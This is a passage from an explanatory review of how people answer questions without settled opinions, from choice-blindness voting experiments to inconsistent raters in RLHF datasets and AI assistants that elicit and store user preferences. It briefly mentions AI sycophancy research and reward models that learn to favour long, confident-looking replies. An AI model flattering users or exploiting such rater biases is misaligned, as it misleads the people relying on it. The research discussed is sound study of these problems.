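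The effect on votes did not appear in Argentina. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2015 presidential runoff and reported it in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017). They ran it online and in the street, where three magicians were the interviewers. Nobody in the street who had named a candidate switched, whereas about five people would have at the Swedish rate of 10%. The online sample was large enough to rule out an effect of more than about three percentage points.

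Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, tried a gentler version during the 2016 US presidential campaign. They moved people's comparisons of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on traits such as courage and experience towards the middle of the scale, then told participants their answers were "open-minded". In person, 94% gave reasons for being so open-minded, as did more than 70% of each candidate's supporters online. But their overall ratings of the candidates did not clearly differ from those of people whose answers had not been changed.

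| Experiment | People | Altered answers they corrected | Overall choice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden 2010, in person | 160 | 22% | Moved 16 points towards the false total |
| Argentina 2015, in person | 56 | 40% | Nobody changed candidate |
| Argentina 2015, online | 3,106 | 45% | 5% changed, against 3.9% with nothing altered |
| United States 2016, in person | 122 | 12% | No clear difference |
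| United States 2016, online | 498 | 41% | No clear difference |

It seems that many people will accept and defend a false answer as their own, since this happened in all three countries. Whether this affects their vote is much more doubtful. The American experiments were a weak test, because the altered answers only moved towards the middle. The Argentine experiments were a stronger test, but the participants were a polarised public shortly before a vote. Some told the magicians that the statements had not affected their political beliefs, and others said they could not bring themselves to vote for the other side. In Sweden, about half of the people who did not shift also mentioned their ideology or how they had voted before. The Swedish shift was measured within minutes of people agreeing that the false total was theirs, so a wish to be consistent could explain it.

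### Merely asking

An ordinary poll does far less to people than these experiments did. A pollster records an answer without later presenting it to the respondent as settled fact or asking them to defend it. An AI assistant that stores a user's stated preferences and acts on them comes closer to the experiments. The research on plain questions is separate and has the advantage of recording what people did.

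In an early example, published by the psychologist Steven Sherman in 1980, 31% of people (14 out of 45) who had first predicted whether they would agree to do some volunteer work later agreed to do it, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein found something similar among consumers in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?* (1993). Asking people once whether they intended to buy a car or a computer raised the share who went on to buy one, but asking repeatedly lowered it among people who had little intention of buying. Repetition seems to have strengthened their reluctance, so the question did not simply make people want to buy.

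Psychologists call this the *question-behaviour effect*. Wood and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests and found a small average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If 20% of people would give blood without being asked about it, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 28%. The effect was larger for easy actions and among students, and there was no clear effect on risky behaviour. There was not much support for any of the usual explanations, such as that the question makes an attitude easier to recall.

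Even 0.24 is probably too high. Another meta-analysis from the same year put the effect at 0.14, with smaller effects in the more carefully controlled studies. One limited to health behaviour found 0.09, along with signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often than studies that don't. At 0.09, the share giving blood would rise from 20% to only about 23%. Two large trials, one on uptake of bowel cancer screening and the other on organ donation, found no effect.

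These studies show that an answer can sometimes change what a person does, but they provide little evidence about whether it can create an opinion. People who say they intend to be screened for cancer already know what screening is and mostly approve of it, so the question may only remind them of it. That would also explain why questions about risky behaviour have so little effect.

A more direct test would be to ask a random half of a sample about an obscure bill, then interview everyone some months later. If the first half were more likely to have a view and to act on it, for example by writing to a politician, the question would have created an opinion. A panel like Converse's can't show this, because it puts the same questions to everyone. Someone who takes a side on the Monetary Control Act in a telephone poll never sees the answer again and has no occasion to use it. They will probably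 forget it, though the title may lead them to the same guess next time.

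## Raters who judge AI answers without a settled preference

Developers train AI assistants partly on people's opinions, usually through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Raters read a message and say which of two replies from a language model is better, or they score a single reply. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgments, and adjust the language model until its replies earn high predicted scores. Because the reward model also scores replies that no rater has seen, a quirk in the ratings can affect millions of conversations.

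Most reward models give each reply a number and convert the gap between two numbers into a probability. If the numbers are equal, the model predicts that raters will choose each reply half the time, and if the gap is 1.1, that they will choose the higher-scoring reply about 75% of the time. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the recorded choices. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these choices depend on the instructions and on time pressure, and a rater may reward a confident reply that is wrong, so the choices are not ground truth.

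Raters usually face an unfiltered question. Few datasets of human preferences let them say they prefer neither reply, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025). *MixDPO* (2026) points out that standard training methods also give a reluctant choice as much weight as an emphatic one.

Rating a reply is easier than judging the Public Affairs Act, because the rater can read what is being judged. But Converse's definition of a non-attitude is too broad to be useful here, because hardly anyone has a view of two particular replies before seeing them, and nearly every rating would count as a non-attitude. It makes more sense to ask whether raters have tastes or values that bear on the replies and would apply them the same way on another day.

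### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers have put much work into how to combine ratings but have hardly asked whether the ratings reflect preferences. They sort responses into four kinds and propose signs for telling them apart.

| Kind | What it is | Sign | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
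| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it | Very different scores for the same item at different times, on content that gives no basis for a preference | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | Different scores for the same content in different words | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
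| Measurement artefact | The answer comes from confusion, carelessness or the layout of the task | Choices that change with the order of the replies, or scores that make no sense | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though it may not be firm | Steady answers over time and across wordings, which fit the rater's answers to related questions | Train on it |

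Someone who forms a judgment on the spot may also give a different score next week. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a very unstable constructed preference can look exactly like a non-attitude, and they separate the two by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that content.

The signs also miss people who consistently misunderstand the task, just as a repeated poll question misses those who always take "monetary control" to mean lower prices. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can give steady answers while judging different things. Ghafouri and colleagues say that only other methods, such as interviews with raters, can detect this.

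### Scoring the same greeting 10, 50 and 100

The researchers looked for these signs in two public datasets. PRISM contains conversations in which people scored the replies of various AI models from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. A computer program found pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and the researchers called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

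Both figures include some reasonable behaviour. The two replies were identical in only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs, and a person may well score different replies differently. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of requests differed in ways the researchers thought should matter. In one pair, for example, one request asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat than the other. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs came from people who had scored the worse request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should.

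The researchers looked more closely at 44 cases in PRISM in which one person had given the same reply from the same model different scores at different times. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, a reply that could seem either balanced or evasive.

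It is hard to imagine a view of a greeting that would produce scores of both 10 and 100. However, PRISM showed people several models' replies at once, so the same greeting might score 100 beside poor replies and 50 beside equally good ones. The 44 cases also can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

All 25 non-attitudes concerned questions of fact or routine exchanges such as greetings and thanks. Although Ghafouri and colleagues worry most about judgments of value, none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks was classified as a non-attitude. This is partly because the researchers used the type of content to help classify the cases. Even so, the data give little support to the idea that raters have no view on contested questions, and fit better with the idea that raters can see such questions in more than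 one way.

The best evidence on wording comes from the three pairs of PluriHarms requests that the researchers judged equivalent, where 17% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Someone who knew nothing about reactors might reasonably find the version with alarms more frightening, though a gap of 100 points is hard to defend. Large gaps were also less common on some subjects. On two questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart.

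### What dropping the inconsistent raters does

The paper's best-known claim is that filtering out the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests and moves average scores by about 13 points on the 100-point scale. Both numbers need correcting or explaining.

The 13 points are the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. The average for all raters is about midway between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points.

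The 18.6% comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took their majority verdict. According to the appendix, verdicts changed on 17 requests when the simulation drew only from the consistent half of raters, and on 11 when it drew only from the inconsistent half. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so 17 is about 11%. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which may be where the published figure comes from, though the paper does not explain it. If so, the figure includes changes that came from dropping the consistent raters.

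Dropping any half of the raters would also change some verdicts. If 52 of 100 people call a request harmful, a random 50 of the 100 will reach the opposite verdict more than a quarter of the time. To show that inconsistency matters, the researchers would need to compare their result with the result of dropping raters at random.

This part of the study also measures inconsistency differently. It compares the spread of all of a person's scores on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with the spread of a random selection of that person's scores, rather than using repeated or reworded items. Suppose a strict rater gives 100 to all five requests about weapons, and another gives them 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100 because some ask for far more dangerous detail. If their other scores are similar, the strict rater counts as more consistent. Yet in the earlier test, the researchers expected raters to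 give higher scores to the more dangerous of two requests on the same theme.

Consistent raters gave higher harm scores, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as evidence that unstable raters are too permissive. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was strong, at -0.65, but the upper limit of the scale may explain part of it, because a person who scores most dangerous requests near 100 has little room to vary within a theme.

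Filtering out inconsistent raters would therefore remove more of the lenient ones, but it would probably not remove any obvious social group. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, race, schooling, income, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, though with only 97 raters in that analysis they could have missed modest differences. A company that trained a model on the remaining raters' judgments might get one that refuses more requests, and it could not tell from consistency alone whether this was an improvement. The researchers say nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

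Developers already remove raters for other reasons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) dropped more than 350 people who had failed several checks, and its reasons for removing raters included pasted comments and suspected use of AI tools. Removing people who didn't do the task is much easier to justify than removing people who did it but gave uneven scores.

Tiredness may also make a rater inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that it varied with wording and content. The checks rule out people who never read the items, but someone can pass a check early in a session and skim an hour later. Comparing early and late ratings would help, since fatigue should make the late ones less consistent. Raters may also be inconsistent because an item is difficult. A rater who is torn over the reply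 about Kanye West may have thought harder about it than someone who rates every neutral reply 70.

### A choice made three times out of four

Someone who prefers reply A to reply B three times out of four could have a weak preference for A. The Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models use, assumes this kind of variation, and the gap of 1.1 mentioned earlier would represent it accurately.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences and agree that training on such choices can be defensible. They object that the model cannot distinguish a weak preference from a non-attitude, where the rater has no preference for the variation to reveal, or from variation that depends on something irrelevant, such as the wording or which reply came first.

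Irrelevant influences seem more serious than random choices. If half of the raters firmly prefer A and the rest choose at random, A will still win 75% of the time, the same share as if everybody leaned mildly towards it. As in polls, people who can't judge do more harm if they all rely on the same clue. Suppose that 40 of 100 raters can tell which of two replies is correct, and 30 of them choose the correct one, which is short. The other 60 can't tell, and 45 of them choose the long reply because it looks thorough. The long reply wins by 55 to 45, and the reward model learns to favour length.

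These raters would give steady answers, so repeating the question or rewording the request would not reliably expose them. A developer would have to vary the length of the replies separately from their accuracy and see which one the raters' choices followed.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their choices. The researchers asked people to compare two replies to their own past questions, one of which drew on an AI's stored information about them. Ten people made the same 75 comparisons again three days later and favoured the same reply 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called a reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but it could easily be chance with so few comparisons. The researchers used only the clear preferences, 291 of 821 judgments, to build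 and test their reward model.

Dropping the mild choices is sensible if they are mostly noise, but they can also reflect real indifference between two good replies. Without them, the reward model has no examples of replies that people thought were nearly equal.

People with a settled view can also change their scores because they come to expect more. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare replies from two unnamed models. They included only models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes saying that "both are bad" rose by 1.7 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. It also rose among people who kept coming back. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner stayed the same. Judged by whether their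 answers were stable over time, some of these voters would seem to have no settled view, when their expectations had probably just risen. Rising expectations seem to affect comparisons between two replies less than scores given to a single reply.

### Letting raters decline

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering "unsure" or "cannot judge", recording how often raters use it and not penalising them for it. Most rating tasks that don't force a choice offer other options instead, such as a tie or a way to reject both replies. Choosing one of these doesn't mean a rater is unsure, because someone who clicks "tie" may be certain that the two replies are equally good, and someone who rejects both has a firm opinion of each.

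Some rating tasks give the same label to someone who knows that both replies are wrong and someone who has no idea. In an evaluation described in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters could choose "Tie" or a single option for "Both bad / cannot judge".

Draws on Chatbot Arena can mean different things. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30% to 40% of the votes in three datasets from the site were draws. Draws were about 35% more likely on questions that an AI model had rated as very easy or fully objective, while the gap between the two models' overall ratings made little difference. Ignoring draws when calculating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by 1% to 3%. A draw on a simple sum usually means that both models got it right, which is weak evidence that they are equally good at anything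 harder.

However, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that ties on the same site were more common between nearly equal models, with a median rate of 21% among the closest pairs. The two findings may be compatible, because this study averaged over hundreds of votes for each pair of models, which would even out the effect of easy questions, while Tang and colleagues looked at single votes, where the question matters most.

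Some evidence suggests that extra options help the trained model, but much of it comes from simulated raters. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), a strong reward model supplied the labels. When those labels could include ties, a small model trained on them picked the better reply 80% of the time on an outside test, compared with 77% when they could not. With five grades of preference, it reached 81%. Training only on ties failed, because a model can fit such data by giving every reply the same score.

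If raters can mark a tie, the training method has to suit that option. *Direct preference optimization* trains the language model on pairs with a winner and a loser, without a reward model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports that adding tied pairs to this method worsened results on translation and summarising. Versions that allowed for the chance of a tie avoided this decline.

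If raters must always pick one of two replies, the reward model learns which of two bad replies is less bad, but not that both are bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let raters reject both and set the value of that option at zero, so a positive score means that people would rather accept the reply than reject it. They compared two ways of choosing among 32 candidate replies to each of 1,000 prompts. When it picked the highest-scoring reply, the model wrongly accepted a bad one 210 times. Stopping early only when a reply passed a stricter threshold cut this to 63, with a small loss in average quality.

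Rho and Lee's raters were also simulated, and the task was to write positive film reviews. The simulated raters always had a score for a reply, even with some random noise added, so the experiment could not show what happens when people have no opinion. The earlier dataset HelpSteer2-Preference let human raters answer "neither response is valid", but its makers removed those answers before training.

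Krosnick and his colleagues worried that survey filters let people choose the easy option instead of thinking, and AI models that act as judges show a similar pattern. *GenArena* (2026) reports that an AI judge of generated images called a tie in nearly 40% of the cases where people had seen a clear winner. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that scoring written replies separately produced ties on 60% of 7,000 pairs, while comparing them directly produced ties on 4%. On pairs where the separate scores had tied but a reference judgment favoured one reply, the direct comparison picked that reply 78.5% of the time. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the near-forced choice had brought out real differences that the scores had hidden.

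The case for an "unsure" option depends on how people behave, and they may behave differently from AI judges. None of these studies gave a random half of its human raters that option and trained a separate model on each half's answers. Survey researchers run similar comparisons, called split-ballot experiments, and one would be easy to run here because both halves could rate the same replies. It would show whether the option mainly removes guesses based on how long or confident a reply is, or mainly loses weak preferences that the other model could have used. If it mainly removes such guesses, the model trained with the option should be better at picking correct replies.

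Companies that pay by the item would have to pay the same for "unsure" as for a choice, or raters would avoid or overuse it depending on which was quicker. They could also repeat some items to check the remaining answers. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 rating budget. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats for each rater, which is enough to find people who answer at random but too few to rank the others. Someone who repeats a choice 80% of the time in the long run could easily score from about 60% to nearly 100% on 20 items, so a company that dropped everyone below 70% would lose some good raters by chance.

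## AI assistants that ask users what they want

Raters judge replies on behalf of everyone who will later use the model. Assistants now also ask individual users what they want, before planning a trip or recommending a product, and use the answers only for that person. The questions presuppose that the user already has a preference. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that many users don't, and that a good assistant would help them form one.

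Their example is a beginner buying hiking boots, who can state a size, a price and a colour but may not know that boots run narrow or wide, or that the depth of the lugs (the studs on the sole) affects which ground is safe to walk on. Someone who has never heard of lugs can't usefully answer a question about them, though judging by the surveys on invented laws, quite a few people would answer anyway.

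### A set of preferences that grows

Saracay and colleagues' model, CoPref, describes a choice among items that differ on a set of features, F. The user has an ideal item, x∗, and the function φ gives any item's value on every feature, so φ(x∗) is a full list of what the user would want. The user doesn't know the whole list. Sₜ is the set of features on which the user has formed a preference by turn t of the conversation, where a turn is one message from each side. Earlier work on such assistants assumed that Sₜ equalled F from the start, so users could answer any question about their preferences.

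For the boots, let F be size, price, colour, width and lug depth. The buyer begins with the first three, so S₁ has three members. If the assistant then shows a narrow boot beside a wide one, the buyer can say which suits, and S₂ has four. Explaining lugs would add the fifth. When the conversation ends, the assistant recommends a few boots and the buyer picks one, judging only by the features in the final set. A buyer who never learned about lugs would have to guess between two boots that differ only in lug depth.

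Which message adds a feature depends on what the user lacks. The researchers took three categories from economists' work on how buyers judge products.

| Kind of feature | What the user needs before forming a preference | What brings it in | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing more | A question | Price |
| Experience | To see real options | Examples | A slogan printed on a shirt |
| Credence | Knowledge of the subject | An explanation | Viscose or lyocell fabric |

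Examples and explanations can bring in search features as well, but a question brings in nothing else.

### Sweaters, films and books

The researchers tested the model with 25 participants, who imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI assistant. They were asked ten questions, each about a different feature, such as neckline or material. They could answer immediately, or ask for examples or a technical explanation and then return to the question. Nobody answered all ten without help. Over the ten questions, 44% asked for both kinds of help and 56% asked for only one. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everybody, so a developer can't use one list of suitable questions for all users.

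People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Saracay and colleagues take this as evidence that the help worked, but they counted any written answer as a preference. Two thirds of the Germans in the online survey rated invented organisations when it didn't offer "don't know", so a high rate of answering is weak evidence that people have a preference. Everyone who asked for help got it before the second question, so the study can't show how many would have answered if the assistant had asked again without helping. The first question was better designed, because asking for help let people admit without embarrassment that they had no view.

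The larger test, a benchmark named CoShop, used simulated shoppers. For each of three catalogues (clothes, films and books), the researchers modelled 100 shoppers on real customers. Each shopper's ideal item, x∗, was the last item that the customer had bought or rated highly. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the shoppers' messages and was given only the features in the current set, which for clothes held about 4 of 37 at the start. Five AI models played the assistant. Each could talk to the shopper for up to five turns before searching the catalogue and recommending five items, from which the shopper chose one.

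Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received the full list of wishes, but when it had to learn them by conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% in a version where a question could bring out any preference, but only 27.7% with all three kinds of feature. GPT-5.2's 56% on clothes was the best score in any catalogue. None of the five models, all of which have newer successors, volunteered technical explanations. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already made clear.

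In a further test, the researchers replaced the assistants' descriptions of example items with full ones that covered every feature in the catalogue. With GPT-4.1 mini as the assistant, the share of preferences that shoppers formed rose from 44% to 61%, and the assistant's score rose from 36% to 46%. This gain depends on CoPref's generous assumption that a user forms a preference as soon as the assistant mentions a feature in the right way, and never loses it. A real shopper who read about 77 features of a cardigan would probably not form a preference about each one.

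The classification of some features is also doubtful. The researchers inferred each shopper's categories from past purchases, and counted a feature as credence when the shopper's preferred value was rare in the catalogue. This made the author's name a credence feature for every simulated reader, although most readers could name a favourite author if asked.

A bigger gap for this report is that the simulated shoppers are designed to draw only on preferences they have already formed, so a question asked too early wastes a turn but does no other harm. A real person might answer anyway, and the assistant would then treat a guess as information.

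### Finding a preference or forming one

Although Saracay and colleagues write of "constructing" preferences, in their formal model x∗ is fixed before the conversation begins. The assistant affects which wishes the user becomes aware of, but not what those wishes are. If a shop's assistant explained fabrics in a way that favoured the one the shop wanted to sell, the user in the model would still end up wanting the fabric that φ(x∗) already contained. The model therefore belongs to the tradition it was meant to replace.

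Researchers in that tradition believe that people have reasonably clear wishes, which careful and neutral questions can uncover. In *Knowing What You Want* (2011), a chapter first published in 1980, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein called this an "article of faith" among researchers. The best argument for it is that it provides a standard for judging whether an assistant is right or wrong. If Ruth wanted a quiet hotel before anyone asked, an assistant that books a noisy one has made a mistake, even if she was happy to be talked into it.

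People also appear to want more than they can list unaided. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three studies in which people asked to name their objectives in important decisions left out nearly half of those they later identified as their own. An assistant that reminded them of these would be uncovering objectives they already had. However, someone who reads "good relations with colleagues" on a list of reasons for taking a job may claim it as an objective simply because it sounds sensible.

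The main difficulty for this view is that two fair ways of asking can uncover opposite wishes. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, a review from 1995, describes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose between two bets, played with chips worth 25 cents:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 | 9 chips |
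| Long shot | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 | 9 chips |

About half the gamblers chose the safe bet and about half chose the long shot. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic's explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so setting one draws attention to the 79 chips the long shot could win, whereas choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

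This inconsistency is costly. Suppose a gambler prefers the safe bet to the long shot, but prices the long shot at 14 chips and the safe bet at 9, and would trade at those prices. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for 14, let her swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 9. She has lost five chips without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

Later experiments still found many reversals when the bets differed in average value. This weakens the objection that people had no strong preference to uncover because the original bets were worth the same on average. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding, but they could not make the reversals disappear either. Reversals did disappear in experimental markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The penalties may have helped people express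 what they had wanted all along or taught them what to want, so this result doesn't show whether their preferences existed beforehand.

The rival view is that people often have no preference to uncover when the matter is new. Saracay and colleagues take this view from a 1991 article by Fischhoff and a 1998 one on consumer choice by James Bettman and others, and Slovic's review also favours it. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) argue that nobody can know in advance what they want in every situation, so people build specific preferences out of more basic values, using whatever cues the situation provides. This explains why a small change in the question can reverse the answer. It also fits the boot buyer, who could hardly have had a hidden wish about lugs before knowing what they were, so the sensible question is whether the buyer's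 preference formed in a good way.

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, thought that surveys that put a price on nature demanded more of respondents than anyone could do unaided. They thought researchers should work like architects, helping people build a defensible value step by step, instead of like archaeologists uncovering one that already exists. Some AI researchers have followed them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a system that talks with users to help them reflect on their values before it records how they want an AI to act.

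On this second view, it is hard to say what makes a preference well formed when there is no earlier one to compare it with. Slovic answers that truth lies in the process. But two equally careful processes may lead the same person to different preferences, for instance by explaining the same facts in a different order. Slovic also reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that doctors who leave a decision to the patient still help construct the patient's preference when they choose how to describe the treatments, and should do so knowingly and without dominating the patient. MacLean offered no simple rules for this. Fischhoff and colleagues add that advertisers and politicians use the same influences to get people to "convince themselves" that they want a product or a candidate. An assistant's developer might have a similar motive if it earns a commission on what the user buys.

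The dispute is narrower than it looks, because uncovering preferences and helping people form them seem to suit different questions. Fischhoff (2006), in *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, divides the task of giving a value into four steps: fixing the question, understanding its terms, working out a specific value from more general ones, and expressing it. People usually have the general values beforehand, and an assistant can get them wrong, but they may form the specific preference only at the third step. So when an assistant asks whether a user cares more about cost or comfort, it seems right to try to uncover what the user already values, and when it asks about lug depth, it seems right to help the user form a preference well.

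### The same question with two buttons and with three

Suppose Ruth is moving £40,000 from an old pension and asks an assistant to suggest a fund. Some funds earn extra income by lending their shares to other investors, with a small risk that a borrower fails to return them. The assistant asks whether she would prefer a fund that lends out its shares or one that doesn't, and shows a button for each. Ruth has never heard of the practice, but lending sounds risky, so she presses "doesn't lend".

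The assistant saves the line "prefers funds that do not lend out shares". It recommends a fund that charges 0.35% a year over one that lends and charges 0.20%, which costs Ruth an extra £60 a year. Eight months later she asks about savings for a grandchild, and the assistant rules out every fund that lends, "since you prefer to avoid them". Ruth remembers pressing the button and may well come to think of the answer as her opinion, since people in the Swedish experiments often defended even answers they had never given.

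The saved line doesn't show that she guessed. Her later behaviour will seem to confirm the saved preference, because she now owns a fund that doesn't lend. Ghafouri and colleagues list steady answers and matching behaviour among the signs of a genuine preference, but here the assistant produced the matching behaviour.

In the second version, the assistant adds an "I have no view" button, and Ruth presses it. The assistant suggests the cheaper fund, mentions that the fund lends out its shares, and saves no preference about share lending. When she later asks about the grandchild's savings, the assistant has no saved preference to apply. If she has since read about share lending and dislikes it, she can say so.

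The third button also has the drawback that Krosnick and his colleagues found in surveys. Another customer, Tom, believes that shareholders should vote at company meetings, and a fund that lends a share gives up the vote that goes with it. He would have objected to lending after a moment's thought, but he is in a hurry and presses "I have no view", so he gets a fund that he would have rejected.

CoPref suggests a way to serve both Tom and Ruth. When someone has no view, the assistant can give a two-sentence explanation and then ask again. Tom would see the connection with voting. Ruth might form a preference or might still not care, so the second question also needs an "I have no view" option. Without it, the assistant would again be forcing her to answer.

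A middle setting is a poor substitute for the third button. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found no clear difference between how people used a slider's midpoint and how they used an "I don't know" button. It also found that the design of the answer screen affected how often people admitted that their preference was incomplete. If Ruth had left a slider on share lending in the middle, an assistant might have recorded her as "moderately concerned".

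Empty answers matter more here than in a poll, where random ones largely cancel out. An assistant acts on each user's answer separately, so every user who guessed is left with the result of that guess.

### What the assistant remembers

Most research on assistants' memory is about the opposite failure, in which the assistant forgets or ignores what the user wants. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that learns of a peanut allergy while polishing a user's email, stores it correctly, and later recommends a Thai dish without taking the allergy into account. Even the best systems in that study acted properly on no more than two thirds of the preferences they had remembered. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) tests whether models infer, remember and follow preferences across long conversations. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) criticizes most such tests for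 checking only whether a model can retrieve a fact from an earlier session, and not whether it can also cope with facts that change.

These things are reasonable to test when the stored fact is an allergy, which a person has whether or not anyone asks. But Ruth may have had no preference about share lending until she was asked. An assistant that followed her guess would still get full marks on a test of how faithfully it follows stored preferences.

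Researchers have begun to study assistants that rely too much on their memories. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a user who asks for audio to help with sleep and gets fast tracks, because the assistant has stored that the user likes music with a strong rhythm. The study found that this kind of error is widespread. In this example, the assistant applied a real preference in the wrong situation. A stored preference that was never real is harder to notice, since it causes trouble even when the assistant applies it in the right situation.

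*HabitusMem* (2026) proposes a design that would help with part of this. The assistant would store beliefs about the user and revise them after each interaction, instead of storing fragments of old conversations. Buying a gift for a friend, for example, should change the belief about the buyer's own taste very little. The assistant could likewise treat Ruth's button press as weak evidence. But it would then treat her purchase of the fund as stronger evidence for the same belief, unless it discounted choices that followed its own recommendation.

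*TellOnce* (2026) stores each correction a user gives a coding assistant as a rule with a limited scope that can change later. For Ruth, the scope might be one pension on one day. An assistant could also easily store how she came to her answer: "Chose 'doesn't lend' from two options in March, without an explanation." An assistant that read this eight months later would have a reason to explain share lending and ask her again.

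### Comparing people with and without questions

The best recent experiment on the effect of an assistant's questions tested how carefully people check the reply. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a group dinner. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with an open matter of taste. The lock, for instance, had to be in place within a week, but participants could install it themselves or have somebody do it. For a random half, the assistant first asked about two of the three matters of taste, offering two answers to each question, and followed the answers it got. It chose at random on any matter of taste it had not asked about. Two of every three replies broke one of the firm requirements.

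| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the reply before judging it | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Replies after which people asked for a different option as a matter of taste | 19% | 11% |

People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better, and they checked its work less. They were more likely to leave a faulty paragraph alone if it dealt with something the assistant had asked about (72%) than if it didn't (59%). If Ruth had told her assistant to keep charges below 0.25%, its question about share lending could have made her less likely to notice that the fund it chose cost 0.35%. The researchers point out that their design can't separate the effect of answering a question from the effect of reading a reply that matches the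 answer.

The last row of the table gives some evidence on whether people had preferences before the assistant asked. If everyone in the group without questions had held a firm preference on all three matters of taste, random choices would have gone against at least one of them in seven out of eight replies. People asked for such a change after only 19% of replies. In the other group, people answered every question the assistant asked, but perhaps most of those answers came from people who hardly minded either way. However, people in the first group may not have known that another option existed, in which case the questions uncovered wishes they would not otherwise have expressed. The decisions were also imaginary, so nobody had to live with a choice they disliked.

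Other recent studies also leave open whether asking people what they want shapes their answers. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants said which way they were leaning before deciding. In the control group, the leaning predicted the final choice in 29 of 30 tasks. This could be because the leaning already existed or because stating it committed people to it. Telling which would require a group that decided without stating a leaning. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared people who discussed policies with a chatbot to people who talked to one about travel, but both groups had answered questions about the policies first, so the comparison can show the effect of the conversation but not of being asked.

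Retests after several days are even rarer. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) followed three people for three days and suggests that users develop preferences about how an assistant questions them, but this finding is not evidence about share lending.

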